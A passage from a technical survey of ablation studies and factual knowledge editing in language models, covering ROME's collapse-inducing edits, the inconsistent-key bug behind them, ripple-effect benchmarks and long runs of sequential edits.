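Masking retrieval heads made little difference on MMLU, GSM8K and MuSiQue when the model answered directly, but lowered its performance considerably when it first wrote out its reasoning. A model that reasons in writing has to keep referring back to the question and to its earlier steps, and the masked model missed important details in them. The heads therefore matter for mathematics because written reasoning involves copying. If they also did the calculations, direct answers should have suffered as well. GSM8K is weak evidence for this, and MMLU is better, because a model of this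 size probably solves few GSM8K problems without written reasoning, so masking could not lower its direct-answer score much.

Later studies have made the method more rigorous. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) hides random strings of characters instead of the original test sentences, which may be in newer models' training data. A model that has memorised a sentence can produce it without copying, which would make masking look less harmful. *Interpreting and Mitigating Unwanted Uncertainty in LLMs* (2025) requires a retrieval score of at least 0.5 and compares masking 10 to 50 of the top heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with masking random ones.

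Induction heads, which have a related function, detect repeated patterns in the prompt. Wu and colleagues credit them with in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Ablating them should therefore lower scores on any benchmark that includes worked examples, even if the model's knowledge is intact. Running the benchmark with and without the examples would show how much of the loss comes from weaker in-context learning.

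### The figures side by side

The losses below are on different scales, so they are comparable only within a row. The last row repeats the results of the 2026 experiment on mathematics heads.

| Study and model | Components removed | Loss on the target | Loss elsewhere | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dai and colleagues, BERT | 20 neurons with high attribution for many facts of a relation | Perplexity up 37% to 141% | Other relations: perplexity up 1% to 10% | None for erasure |
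| Chang and colleagues, Pythia-6.9B | 0.5% of neurons, chosen by Hard Concrete | 57.7% of the passage's tokens | Other memorised passages also worse | Text planted in known neurons |
| Tang and colleagues, Llama-2-70B | Neurons active mainly in one or two languages, about 5,000 to 6,200 per language | Score down 1.39 (scale of 1 to 10) | Other languages down 0.63 | Random neurons: no change on average |
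| Pochinkov and Schoots, OPT-6.7B | MLP neurons more active on code, in steps of 2% | Code accuracy down 80% | General text accuracy down 20% | Random neurons, shown only in plots |
| Pochinkov and Schoots, GPT-2 Large | 6.5% of attention neurons, more active on toxic text | Toxic outputs from 3.5% to 0.3% | Perplexity from 18.0 to 18.5 | None reported |
| Pochinkov and Schoots, Llama-2-7B | 0.5% of MLP and 0.5% of attention neurons, more active on toxic text | Toxic outputs from 1.5% to 0% | MMLU from 33.6% to 33.0% | None reported |
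| Wu and colleagues, several models | 50 heads with the highest retrieval scores | Hidden-sentence score below 50 | Document questions: F1 down 9.2% to 23.1% (Mistral) | Random heads: much smaller loss |
| *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization*, Llama-3.1-8B | 5 heads whose removal hurt GSM8K most | GSM8K down 40.6% | Arithmetic down 60.2% | Random heads: GSM8K down about 6% |

### Explaining a side effect

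There are three common explanations when an ablation harms tasks other than the target behaviour. The ablated component may serve several functions, as the neurons shared by French and Spanish seem to. The other task may depend on the target behaviour, as reasoning in writing depends on copying. Or the value that replaces the component's output may disrupt later layers.

A researcher can separate these causes of lost accuracy by ablating the same components on different tasks and with different replacement values. Suppose that zeroing some copying heads lowers accuracy by 20 points on questions that require copying and by 8 points on similar questions that don't, while replacing the heads' outputs with their averages lowers it by 15 and 3 points. The zeros would then account for 5 points of each loss. The remaining 3 points on the questions without copying would come from removing the heads'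 other functions. Subtracting those 3 points from the remaining 15 on the copying questions would leave 12 points due to the loss of copying itself.

This arithmetic assumes that the effects are additive and that the model starts with similar accuracy on both kinds of question. It can also undercount shared functions, since mean ablation preserves whatever a component contributes to every text. Ablating with the best constant from Li and Janson's method would be another useful comparison.

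None of the studies in the table reports the whole experiment. Wu and colleagues varied the task but not the replacement value. Their masked models still wrote fluently and, when answering directly, did about as well as before masking, so general disruption is unlikely to have caused the losses in written reasoning.

Instead of zeroing pruned neurons, Pochinkov and Schoots also tried adjusting the output to include each neuron's average activation, but early tests on attention neurons went badly. The collapse of Llama-2-7B, however, seemed to come from pruning MLP neurons, so those tests don't show whether zeroing caused it. Repeating the second pruning step with mean ablation would help to find out.

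Ablating random components as a control isn't enough to rule out disruption. Components chosen for a behaviour tend to be more active than random ones, at least on the target text, so zeroing them changes the model's internal state more. In Llama-2-70B, a neuron had to activate on more than 51.5% of tokens in at least one language to be selected as a language neuron, and only about 5% of activation rates exceeded that threshold. A fairer control would use random neurons from the same layers with similar average activations.

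In the language experiments, French is unlikely to have suffered because it depends on Spanish, since answering in French doesn't require Spanish. To test for shared neurons, a researcher could zero only the neurons that are active in Spanish but not in French. If French then stayed intact, the overlap would explain the earlier loss. If French still got worse, the cause would have to be disruption or a Spanish neuron that affects French even though it rarely activates on it.

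Mean ablation of the five mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B did nearly as much harm as zeroing them, so the replacement value explains little of the loss. A researcher could test whether the heads mainly do arithmetic by asking the ablated model which operation a word problem calls for, without having it calculate the answer. If the model still chose correctly, arithmetic would be the heads' main function, and its loss would not be collateral damage.

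## What a single factual edit can break

Most single edits leave a model's general abilities intact, but a few destroy them. Yang and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT, constrained fine-tuning and MEND (which trains a second network to predict the weight change) on three models. They made each edit on a fresh copy of the model, then measured perplexity and counted anything above 1,000 as a collapse. The collapses they report for these methods all came from ROME edits based on CounterFact's false statements. ROME caused none in GPT-J when the edits came from the question-answering dataset ZsRE.

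### The edits that collapse a model

Single edits with ROME collapsed GPT-2 XL on 77 of the 21,919 statements in CounterFact (about 1 in 285), GPT-J on 85 (1 in 258) and Llama-2-7b on 21 (1 in 1,044). These collapses came from only 107 different statements, which Yang and colleagues collected in a set called HardCF. If none of the 21 statements that collapsed Llama-2-7b also collapsed the other two models, then GPT-2 XL and GPT-J collapsed on 76 of the same statements.

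For each model, they ran benchmarks on the edited version with the highest perplexity:

| Model | PIQA | HellaSwag | LAMBADA | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 70.8% → 52.7% | 40.0% → 25.7% | 44.6% → 0% | 68 → 179,838 |
| GPT-J | 75.4% → 51.9% | 49.5% → 26.2% | 61.4% → 0% | 50 → 184,391 |
| Llama-2-7b | 78.5% → 50.9% | 57.1% → 26.1% | 68.1% → 0.1% | 37 → 7,751 |

All nine benchmark scores fell to about chance. Scores also dropped sharply in the 30 edited versions of GPT-J with the highest perplexity, so the drops in the table aren't isolated cases.

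In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subjects of these edits were mostly single common words at the start of the prompt, such as "France", "Xbox" and "Minecraft". One edit that collapsed GPT-J changed Canada's membership from NATO to FIFA. In Llama-2-7b, the subjects were usually names ending in a full stop, such as "Joe Garagiola Sr." and "Bandai Co., Ltd." The new facts were no stranger than those in harmless edits, one of which changed Jon Larsen from a jazz musician to an opera performer.

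Yang and colleagues then used the pattern to produce more such edits. They asked GPT-3.5 for false statements about well-known single-word subjects and got 1,392 after removing duplicates. ROME collapsed GPT-2 XL on 469 of these (34%), nearly a hundred times the rate for CounterFact. The form of the subject therefore predicts much of the risk, although two-thirds of the statements did not collapse the model.

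### Disabling edits

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, found the same problem while making up to 1,000 ROME edits in a row. Performance declined slowly and then collapsed at a single edit, which they called a disabling edit. When they applied the disabling edits to unedited models, those models also broke, so the collapse did not require damage from earlier edits.

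These disabling edits moved the layer's weights much further than normal edits did. The average distance from the original weights, divided by the number of neurons in the layer, was 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ after a disabling edit and 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ after a normal one. The paper calls this three orders of magnitude, but the ratio is about 400.

The disabling edits still passed the usual test of success, which is whether the new fact becomes more probable than the old one. A researcher who ran only that test would have no reason to suspect a problem.

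### Two keys in one formula

Two groups independently traced the collapses to ROME's released code. *Rebuilding ROME* compares the code with the published formula. *The Fall of ROME* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also explains why the discrepancy matters only for certain subjects.

Let k̄ be the averaged key that ROME's formula is meant to use, computed with random texts in front of the subject's name. The intended weight change is

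(v∗ − Wk̄)(C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ / (k̄ᵀC⁻¹k̄)

where v∗ is the new value and C the covariance of the keys. The code also computes a bare key, k°, from the prompt with nothing in front of it, and uses it in two of the places where k̄ belongs:

(v∗ − Wk°)(C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ / (k̄ᵀC⁻¹k°)

The most important difference is in the denominator. In the intended formula, it is the squared length of the whitened key, so it is always positive. In the code, it measures the overlap between two different whitened vectors. If these are nearly perpendicular, the denominator is close to zero and the weight change becomes very large.

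In the earlier two-neuron example, k̄ = (0.8, 0.6) and C is the identity matrix. The intended denominator is 1, so the output for the unrelated key (1, 0) moves by 0.8 times the edit vector. If the bare key is (0.6, −0.75), the denominator in the code is 0.48 − 0.45 = 0.03, and the output for (1, 0) moves by 0.8/0.03, or about 27 times the edit vector.

The faulty formula also explains why edits that disable the model still succeed. When the weight change acts on k°, the overlap cancels between the numerator and denominator, so the edited matrix returns exactly v∗. The usual test prompt has no text before it, so it produces k°, and the edit works on that prompt however much it disturbs everything else.

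Measurements in *The Fall of ROME* confirm that the denominator is to blame. These are the averages for the collapse cases and for 1,000 random CounterFact edits that did no such damage:

| Model | Numerator, collapse | Numerator, normal | Denominator, collapse | Denominator, normal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 168.55 | 79.91 | 0.04 | 9.60 |
| GPT-J | 140.27 | 88.69 | 0.04 | 12.78 |
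| Llama-2-7b | 4.57 | 16.52 | 0.01 | 2.63 |

The average numerator differs between collapse edits and normal ones by a factor of four at most, and the average denominator by a factor of 240 to 320. Dividing the average numerator by the average denominator gives a rough size for the weight change. By this estimate, collapse edits were about 70 times as large as normal ones in Llama-2-7b and about 500 times as large in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The ratio of 500 is close to the ratio of 400 for disabling edits.

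MEMIT doesn't have this weakness. Gupta and colleagues took facts that had broken a model late in a run of MEMIT edits and applied them first instead, and the model didn't break. They suggest that MEMIT is safer because it spreads the change over several layers. A simpler explanation is that, for a single fact, MEMIT's formula divides by 1 plus a quantity that can't be negative, so the denominator never falls below 1.

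### Why the first token is different

The bare key differs sharply from the averaged key when the subject is the first token of the prompt. The model processes "France" as a first token when nothing precedes it, but as a later token when random text does. Nearly all the collapse cases in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J had a single-token subject at the start of the prompt.

*The Fall of ROME* tests this in two ways. The first tokens of harmless prompts in GPT-2 XL had the same unusual kind of key, even without any editing. When the researchers put random text before the prompts that caused collapse, the subjects' keys became normal. The cause is therefore the subject's position, not anything about France or Xbox. This may also explain why many of the statements from GPT-3.5 were harmless, since a single word can span several tokens and ROME takes its key from the last one.

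The researchers suspect that first tokens are unusual because they can attend only to themselves. In T5's encoder, where each token can also attend to later ones, first tokens looked like other tokens. The position embedding, which tells the model where a token is in the text, is only part of the cause. Giving the first token the second token's position embedding lowered average perplexity in GPT-2 XL's collapse cases from 19,878 to 1,398, but made little difference in GPT-J.

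Llama-2-7b does not collapse under these edits because its tokenizer puts a special marker at the start of every text, so the subject is never the first token. Without the marker, edits from the GPT-2 XL and GPT-J cases also collapsed Llama-2-7b, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B.

Llama-2-7b's collapses, which occur on names ending in a full stop, are harder to explain. The tiny denominators show that the two keys conflict in these cases too, but *The Fall of ROME* doesn't establish why.

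### Making the keys consistent

The obvious repair is to use the averaged key everywhere. *Rebuilding ROME* calls this version r-ROME, and *The Fall of ROME* calls it C-ROME. It prevented every collapse in HardCF. These are the highest perplexities after single edits:

| Model | Unedited | Collapse cases, original code | Collapse cases, consistent keys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8 | 26,085 | 70.7 |
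| GPT-J | 49.0 | 25,909 | 51.8 |
| Llama-2-7b | 33.2 | 10,575 | 33.2 |

The peak perplexities with the original code differ from those in the earlier experiments on the same cases, so a collapsed model's exact perplexity means little. All the peaks are far above 1,000.

However, the repaired edits mostly failed to change the answer. On the collapse cases, only 5% of edits succeeded in GPT-2 XL, 31% in GPT-J and 19% in Llama-2-7b, whereas normal edits usually succeed more than 90% of the time. The corrected method stores the new fact under the averaged key, but the test prompt produces the bare key. The share of the edit that reaches the bare key is

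k̄ᵀC⁻¹k° / k̄ᵀC⁻¹k̄

The numerator is the overlap that made the faulty denominator so small. If it is 0.04 and the corrected denominator is about 10, similar to the values for normal edits, only 0.4% of the edit takes effect. Correcting the denominator stops the mismatch between the two keys from making the edit far too strong, but the mismatch then makes the edit miss its target.

When the researchers put random text in front of the test prompts, every edit to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J succeeded. The edits had therefore stored the new facts in the weights without harming these models. The prefix did not help Llama-2-7b, where edit success fell from 19% to 13%, so that model may have been unharmed only because the edits did almost nothing.

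Even with a prefix, the edits carried over to only 17% of reworded questions in the GPT-2 XL collapse cases and 33% in GPT-J, compared with 42% and 50% for normal edits. *Keys to Robust Edits* (2025) treats this as a more general weakness of the keys. A good key has to match the different ways of naming a subject without matching unrelated subjects. The paper adds a trained module that brings the keys for different wordings closer together, and a gate that controls whether the edit applies to each token. On robustness tests, this raised success rates by up to 66.4% across several methods and models. Those methods included r-ROME, which uses the same key throughout, so using a key consistently doesn't guarantee that it is a good one.

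*Rebuilding ROME* also tests the opposite repair, p-ROME, which uses the bare key everywhere. This makes the formula consistent too, but an edit may then affect unrelated texts. At the layer ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, the keys of different first tokens are almost identical, with an average distance of 0.58 from their common centre, compared with 13.9 for later tokens. An edit about France that used its bare key would therefore probably also affect the first word of many other texts. This is a prediction, because *Rebuilding ROME* doesn't report p-ROME's results separately for subjects like France.

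### Knowledge-neuron edits

KN edits also destroy models, which the fault in ROME's code can't explain. Gu and colleagues applied KN to facts from ZsRE and tested the edited models on eight tasks, including mathematics, summarisation, dialogue and sentiment analysis. A single edit to the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA brought all eight scores down to nearly zero. Yang and colleagues applied KN to the first thousand CounterFact statements, one at a time, in each of their three models, and also found frequent collapses. ROME, by contrast, causes collapse in fewer than 1 edit in 250.

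Three of the eight tasks have only two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. A score near zero on these tasks means the model had mostly stopped giving either answer. As with Qin and colleagues' damaged models, this shows that the model failed to respond in the required form, but not how much knowledge survived.

Gu and colleagues attribute the side effects of editing to excessive changes to the weights, but they measured those changes only for ROME in GPT-2 XL, so the cause of the KN collapses is less certain. KN has no equivalent of C to protect common keys, so the vector it adds to a neuron's output weights affects every text on which the neuron is active. The damage would be worst for a neuron with a huge activation on all text. Measuring how active the chosen neurons are on unrelated passages would help test this explanation.

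### Leakage from ordinary edits

Ordinary ROME edits have much smaller side effects, but the faulty code made some of those worse too. Among the 1,000 normal edits in *The Fall of ROME*, the largest increase in perplexity was about 8% in GPT-2 XL, 4% in GPT-J and 11% in Llama-2-7b. With consistent keys, the largest increases were about 2%, 3% and 1%.

The same formula can account for this. If the overlap between the bare and averaged keys is 80% of the averaged key's overlap with itself, the faulty code divides by 80% of the correct amount. With the same edit vector, the weight change and its leakage onto every other key are then both 25% larger. The model collapses when that 80% falls close to zero.

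How much the repair helps preserve facts about neighbouring subjects depends on the model. *Rebuilding ROME* reports results for 5,000 single edits. In GPT-J, the neighbourhood score rose from 75.8% with the original code to 80.6% with r-ROME and 80.0% with p-ROME, so the gain came from using one key consistently. In GPT-2 XL, the score rose only from 75.8% to 76.4% with r-ROME.

Some leakage probably remains in GPT-J as well. *Rebuilding ROME* doesn't give a score for the unedited model, but Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues measured 83% for it on their own sample of prompts. r-ROME's 80.6% suggests a loss of two or three points from that figure, though the different samples could explain part of the gap.

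The fault in the code therefore explains all the HardCF collapses but only some of the leakage, because related subjects still overlap whichever single key is chosen. A perplexity check on 50 sentences detects the rare collapse. Leakage can accompany any edit, even one that hardly changes perplexity, so detecting it requires questions about other facts.

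## Tests of related facts after an edit

To test related facts, a researcher has to know which of them the edit should change. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, worked this out from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has an average of 19 to 27 questions per edit, all about facts within two steps of the edited one. In their main example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The six tests then check the following:

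| Test | Right answer after the edit | What a wrong answer indicates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's sibling is Prince | Failure to carry the edit through |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | Failure to carry the edit through |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) include Carminowe | Failure to carry the edit through |
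| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson, the same man, has Carminowe as a sibling | Failure to carry the edit through |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | Damage |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before | Damage |

A model that fails one of the first four tests, the carry-through tests, may be repeating its old answer without having lost any knowledge.

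The right answer about Prince's mother is open to dispute. Under one of the benchmark's rules, siblings have the same mother, so a new brother could imply a new mother. Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *ChainEdit*, point out that a new sibling allows two consistent updates, because either sibling could take the other's parents. A test that accepts only one of these updates counts the other as an error.

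### What the scores measure

Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had succeeded, and only questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Relation specificity therefore starts at 100%, and any lower score is a loss. These are the results for GPT-2 XL, averaged over recent facts, random facts and facts about popular subjects:

| Method | Relation specificity | Logical generalisation | Compositionality I | Compositionality II |
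| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROME | 37.6% | 26.5% | 37.9% | 37.7% |
| MEMIT | 39.1% | 29.0% | 35.3% | 39.1% |
| MEND | 34.4% | 39.1% | 17.0% | 13.6% |

After a successful ROME edit, the model got about 62% of the relation-specificity questions wrong, although it had answered all of them correctly before. Neighbourhood scores miss this damage because they come from questions about other subjects. The leakage ratio should be high here, since different questions about one subject produce similar keys. ROME scored 26.5% on logical generalisation, so nearly three-quarters of the required updates didn't happen, but this score doesn't measure how much knowledge the edits destroyed.

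Across four models, from GPT-2 XL to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, the editing methods averaged 38% to 66% over all six tests. This average doesn't separate damage from failure to update facts that follow from the edit, and the easiest tests raise it. For example, MEMIT averaged 49.6% in GPT-2 XL on popular subjects. It scored 100% on aliasing and preservation but averaged only 24% on the other four tests.

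The preservation score is also unreliable. There is only about one preservation question for every two edits, and MEMIT's score in GPT-2 XL was 100% on popular subjects but 20% on random ones. The questions are also awkwardly worded. For example, one asks for a sibling of Prince "which is not" Carminowe, and a model that answers as if the "not" were absent will fail even if it can still recall his sister, Tyka Nelson.

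Filtering the questions makes models harder to compare. On average, 29% of the questions about recent facts passed the filter for GPT-2 XL, compared with 87% of those about popular subjects for LLaMA. Filtering by edit success also makes methods harder to compare. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies RippleEdits to 100 edits and scores only the successful ones, which numbered between 18 and 99 depending on the model and method. According to the paper, the resulting scores should not be compared directly, because a method that succeeds only on easy edits might also do better on the related questions.

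Cohen and colleagues read 200 of ROME's failures on LLaMA to see what the edited models output instead of the right answer. The model gave the original answer in 20.5% of these cases, abstained with a phrase such as "unknown" or "a mystery" in 45%, and gave a wrong answer or unrelated text in 34.5%. They conclude that edits introduce errors more often than they leave the old answer in place.

However, the sample covers the whole benchmark. In a test for damage, the original answer is correct, so a failure can never count as "no change". Abstaining also means different things in different tests. If a model no longer names Prince's mother, the edit has caused damage, but if it doesn't name the profession of his new brother, it has only failed to draw a conclusion. Separate counts for the two kinds of test would show how much of the abstention is damage.

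### Stating the fact in the prompt

Cohen and colleagues compared these methods with a baseline that changes no weights and instead puts the new fact before the question, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that". In LLaMA, the baseline scored 29 points higher than ROME on average. On popular subjects, the baseline scored 57.2% on logical generalisation, compared with 22.0% for ROME, and 78.0% on relation specificity, compared with 20.6% for ROME.

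LLaMA therefore already had much of the knowledge and reasoning ability needed to work out the consequences of a new fact. Rewriting the weights made the model repeat the new answer but did not enable it to reason from that answer in the same way.

The baseline's 78.0% on relation specificity is also a useful control. Its weights are intact, so lost knowledge can't explain the missing 22 points. Mentioning an imaginary fact must have interfered with the model's recall or made it unclear which other facts should change. Some of ROME's failures could have a similar cause, but the gap of 57 points between the two methods suggests most of them come from the weight change. The gap is only approximate, because each method is scored on its own successful edits.

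The baseline of stating the fact in the prompt works only if the model can use that information. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) found in *RIPPLECOT* that the baseline beat ROME by 82.0% to 68.7% in Vicuna-7B, a chat model, but lost by 26.1% to 48.4% in the older GPT-J. Adding five worked examples of step-by-step reasoning raised the baseline's scores to 89.8% in Vicuna-7B and 47.5% in GPT-J, where it was still no better than ROME.

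In a related test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Dong and colleagues left the edited fact in the weights but put the other fact needed for the answer in the prompt. For instance, if an edit changes which university someone attended, the prompt might state where the new university is. With MEMIT-Merge, a variant of MEMIT, the combined score on the two compositionality tests rose from 33.2% to 68.4%, so many composition failures seem to come from not recalling the second fact. The logical generalisation score rose only from 19.3% to 33.1%, so most failures on that test have some other cause.

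### Similar gradients

Researchers have proposed two explanations of which related facts an edit will affect. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, argue that an edit spreads to facts stored in similar weights. They measure this with GradSim, the cosine similarity between two gradients:

GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(aᵧ | qᵧ))

Here qₓ and aₓ are the question and original answer for the edited fact, qᵧ and aᵧ are those for the related fact, and each gradient is taken with respect to the model's weights. A small step along one gradient changes the probability of the other answer roughly in proportion to the dot product of the two gradients. If two facts have similar gradients, the probabilities of their answers should therefore rise or fall together, whether or not the facts are logically related.

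The researchers edited GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7b with ROME and MEMIT, then measured how much each edit raised the probability of the correct new answer to each RippleEdits question. They also sampled 50 answers per question and counted how many contained the correct one. GradSim's Pearson correlation with these measures was as high as 0.85, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The results formed two clusters, which the researchers think are successful and failed edits. If so, part of the correlation may come from whether the edit worked at all, not from how far it spread to related facts.

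Qin, Zhang and colleagues found that GradSim correlated with the change in the answer's probability on the four carry-through tests, but they found no significant correlation on relation specificity or preservation. GradSim therefore helps predict which consequences of an edit a model will reflect, but this experiment gives no evidence that it predicts damage.

Some failure cases show that an edit can affect related facts illogically. After an edit changed Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syria, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The original and negated statements had very similar gradients. When asked what language he speaks, the models tended to change their answer from "English" to "Syria" instead of "Arabic", and gradient similarity (GradSim) was higher for "Syria" than for "Arabic".

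### Closeness in hidden space

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, argue instead that edits disturb facts that the model represents similarly to the edited fact, even when the two are not logically related. They took about 30,000 facts from a knowledge graph and built a second graph that connects facts with similar embeddings (the vectors that represent them). They then edited GPT-2 XL and measured how perplexity changed at different distances from the edited fact in each graph.

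A single ROME edit in a dense part of the graph fits their account. Perplexity fell by 2.20 for the nearest facts in the knowledge graph and rose by 4.69 for unconnected ones. In the similarity graph the order was reversed. Perplexity rose by 1.05 for the nearest facts and fell by 0.96 for unconnected ones. But after 50 such edits, perplexity in the similarity graph had risen more for unconnected facts (90.04) than for the nearest ones (81.91). Wang and colleagues give no correlation coefficient and tested only one model, so their results cast doubt on logical distance as a guide to damage but don't establish that similarity is a good guide.

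Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, compared the two explanations directly. Their measure, CLaRE, is the cosine similarity between two facts' hidden states at the last token of the subject's name. They take the states from the last of the middle layers that causal tracing links to factual recall. For each of three models they chose 1,000 pairs of facts, edited one fact in each pair, and measured how far the log-probability of the original answer to the other had moved in either direction. These are the rank correlations with that movement, across five editing methods:

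| Model | GradSim | CLaRE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.53 to 0.56 | 0.75 to 0.82 |
| GPT-J | 0.51 to 0.60 | 0.80 to 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.31 to 0.47 | 0.70 to 0.80 |

CLaRE did better in every case. This is expected from the leakage formula, because hidden states at the subject's last token are closely related to the keys that ROME and MEMIT use. In GPT-J, the fact that Kate Winslet is a British citizen had a CLaRE score above 0.7 with 1,257 of the 11,427 facts in the collection. Baser and colleagues expect editing such facts to cause the most widespread disturbance, although the count measures similarity rather than damage.

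The correlations are probably stronger than they would be for random pairs, because Baser and colleagues chose pairs to cover a wide range of disturbance. An edit may barely disturb most facts, and those are harder to rank. Some of their results are also inconsistent. For the overall shift in Llama 3's output scores after AlphaEdit edits, one table gives a correlation of 0.88 and another gives 0.65, apparently for the same pairs and layer. Both are above GradSim's 0.44.

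GradSim's moderate correlations here may be consistent with the earlier finding that it fails to predict damage. Baser and colleagues counted movement in either direction, whereas Qin, Zhang and colleagues counted rises as positive and falls as negative. If similar gradients make an answer more likely to move but don't determine which way, the correlation would appear only in the first measure. Because Baser and colleagues' measure ignores direction, a high CLaRE score also predicts change in general, including harmless or even helpful changes.

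Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, separated the facts that should change after an edit from those that shouldn't. In GPT-J, facts that should have stayed the same were damaged more often when their keys were close to the edited fact's key. For facts that should change, the edit carried over best when the keys were moderately close, and could carry over less well when the keys were very close and the facts needed different new answers. Closeness therefore helps to predict where an edit will have an effect, but a method that relies on it can't be used to distinguish a necessary update from damage. All these studies are correlational, since none of them changed how close two facts were and then repeated the edit.

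### Whether better carry-through costs more damage

ChainEdit, a method by Dong and colleagues, works out the consequences of an edit and writes them into the model along with the edit. It searches Wikidata for rules, such as "a person's mother is usually their father's spouse", and keeps those that the language model itself rates as always or usually true. If an edit makes Carol the father of Alice, ChainEdit queries the model for Carol's spouse. If the model returns "Mary", ChainEdit writes both "Alice's father is Carol" and "Alice's mother is Mary" in one batch.

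With MEMIT in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised logical generalisation from 18.6% to 58.7%, and relation specificity and preservation also rose slightly. However, the success rate of the edit itself dropped from 99.8% to 90.0%. MEMIT works less well when writing several facts about one subject because their keys are so similar. MEMIT-Merge, which addresses this problem, kept the success rate at 98.2%.

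The gain in logical generalisation is weak evidence of better reasoning. ChainEdit takes its rules from the same database that RippleEdits uses, and for the same relations, so it often writes the tested facts into the model. Compositionality improved only from 34.3% to 37.4%.

Other methods give further comparisons. The method introduced in *SUIT* (2025) changes how an editor computes keys and values. Huang and colleagues' method, JNO, chooses the new values for a group of related facts together and penalises changes that would affect facts it should preserve. The table shows what happened to one carry-through test and one damage test in each comparison:

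| Change of method | Logical generalisation | Relation specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding ChainEdit to MEMIT | 18.6% → 58.7% | 38.0% → 41.9% |
| Adding ChainEdit to MEMIT-Merge | 19.3% → 61.5% | 40.1% → 39.6% |
| Adding ChainEdit to fine-tuning (filtered questions) | 13.9% → 78.4% | 69.3% → 47.5% |
| Replacing AlphaEdit with SUIT | 21.0% → 25.7% | 59.7% → 50.0% |
| Replacing AlphaEdit with JNO | 60.5% → 72.1% | 55.7% → 72.4% |

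Only the changes within a row are comparable, because the studies used different questions and procedures. For instance, Huang and colleagues had every method write the related facts into the model, which is probably why AlphaEdit scores much higher on logical generalisation in their study than in *SUIT*.

ChainEdit improved carry-through to related facts but reduced specificity, by a large amount under fine-tuning and by less with SUIT. The fine-tuning result comes from a version of the benchmark limited to questions for which the model knew the intermediate facts. On the original questions, ChainEdit appears to improve specificity under fine-tuning, but the baseline scores are nearly identical to those for MEMIT-Merge on every measure. This looks like a copying error, so the filtered result is more trustworthy. When Dong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 100 edits at once,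 adding ChainEdit also cut the preservation score from 24.4% to 11.6%.

The results for JNO are the best evidence that an editing method can protect other facts without weakening logical generalisation. When Huang and colleagues removed the penalty that protects other facts, relation specificity in Llama 3 8B fell from 72.4% to 56.1%, but logical generalisation fell only from 72.1% to 70.8%. When they removed the part that coordinates related updates, logical generalisation fell to 61.2% and specificity only to 68.3%. Each part therefore mainly improved one of the two measures in this model.

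*MetaKE* (2026) also reports improvements over AlphaEdit on both kinds of test in Llama 3 8B. Among the five older methods that Huang and colleagues tested in GPT-J, those with better carry-through did not consistently do more damage. GLAME, which uses a knowledge graph to plan its edits, had the best carry-through (68.2%) and did the least damage (54.5% of the facts it should have preserved). AlphaEdit had the second-best carry-through (66.8%) and did the most damage (71.2%).

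These comparisons cover damage only close to the edit. Cohen and colleagues note that if an edit to the capital of France changed the model's answer about the population of Poland, RippleEdits wouldn't detect it. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) makes the same criticism of tests that fix the list of related facts in advance, and checks for damage to all the facts that a model previously answered correctly. A method that writes ten consequences along with each edit makes more changes that could alter distant facts, so a stable score on relation specificity doesn't show that the extra changes were harmless.

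## Long runs of edits

Keeping a model's facts up to date would take many edits. In 2024, several groups applied dozens to thousands of edits to a single model, mostly with the published versions of ROME and MEMIT. In most of these runs, the model eventually stopped working. This took anywhere from about twenty edits to well over a thousand, even with the same editing method.

### Gradual loss, then collapse

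Gupta and colleagues drew four random samples of 1,000 facts from CounterFact and wrote each sample into GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, one fact at a time. No subject appeared twice in a sample, so no edit was meant to change an earlier one. About every ten edits, they tested whether the model still gave the facts they had written. They also tested it on four language tasks, including judging sentiment and recognising paraphrases.

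With ROME, the damage came in two phases. At first nearly every edit succeeded, while the neighbourhood score and the task scores slowly fell and the model forgot a few earlier edits. Then, between about 100 and 1,000 edits, the model abruptly forgot almost all the earlier edits and failed all four tasks. New edits also began to fail.

The disabling edits described earlier explain much of this spread. About 1 in 258 CounterFact edits collapsed GPT-J on its own. A run in random order has a 32% chance of including one of these within 100 edits and a 98% chance within 1,000. ROME's turning point on CounterFact therefore depends largely on when the first such edit occurs, so it is a poor measure of the accumulated damage from ordinary edits.

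MEMIT lasted longer than ROME. In a run of 2,000 edits to GPT-J, again one fact at a time, the model collapsed after around 1,400. Until then it kept its task scores, and it forgot about a third as many earlier facts as with ROME. GPT-2 XL did worse, losing the ability to recognise paraphrases long before it collapsed. The facts that triggered MEMIT's collapses were harmless when edited first, so the earlier edits must have made the models more fragile.

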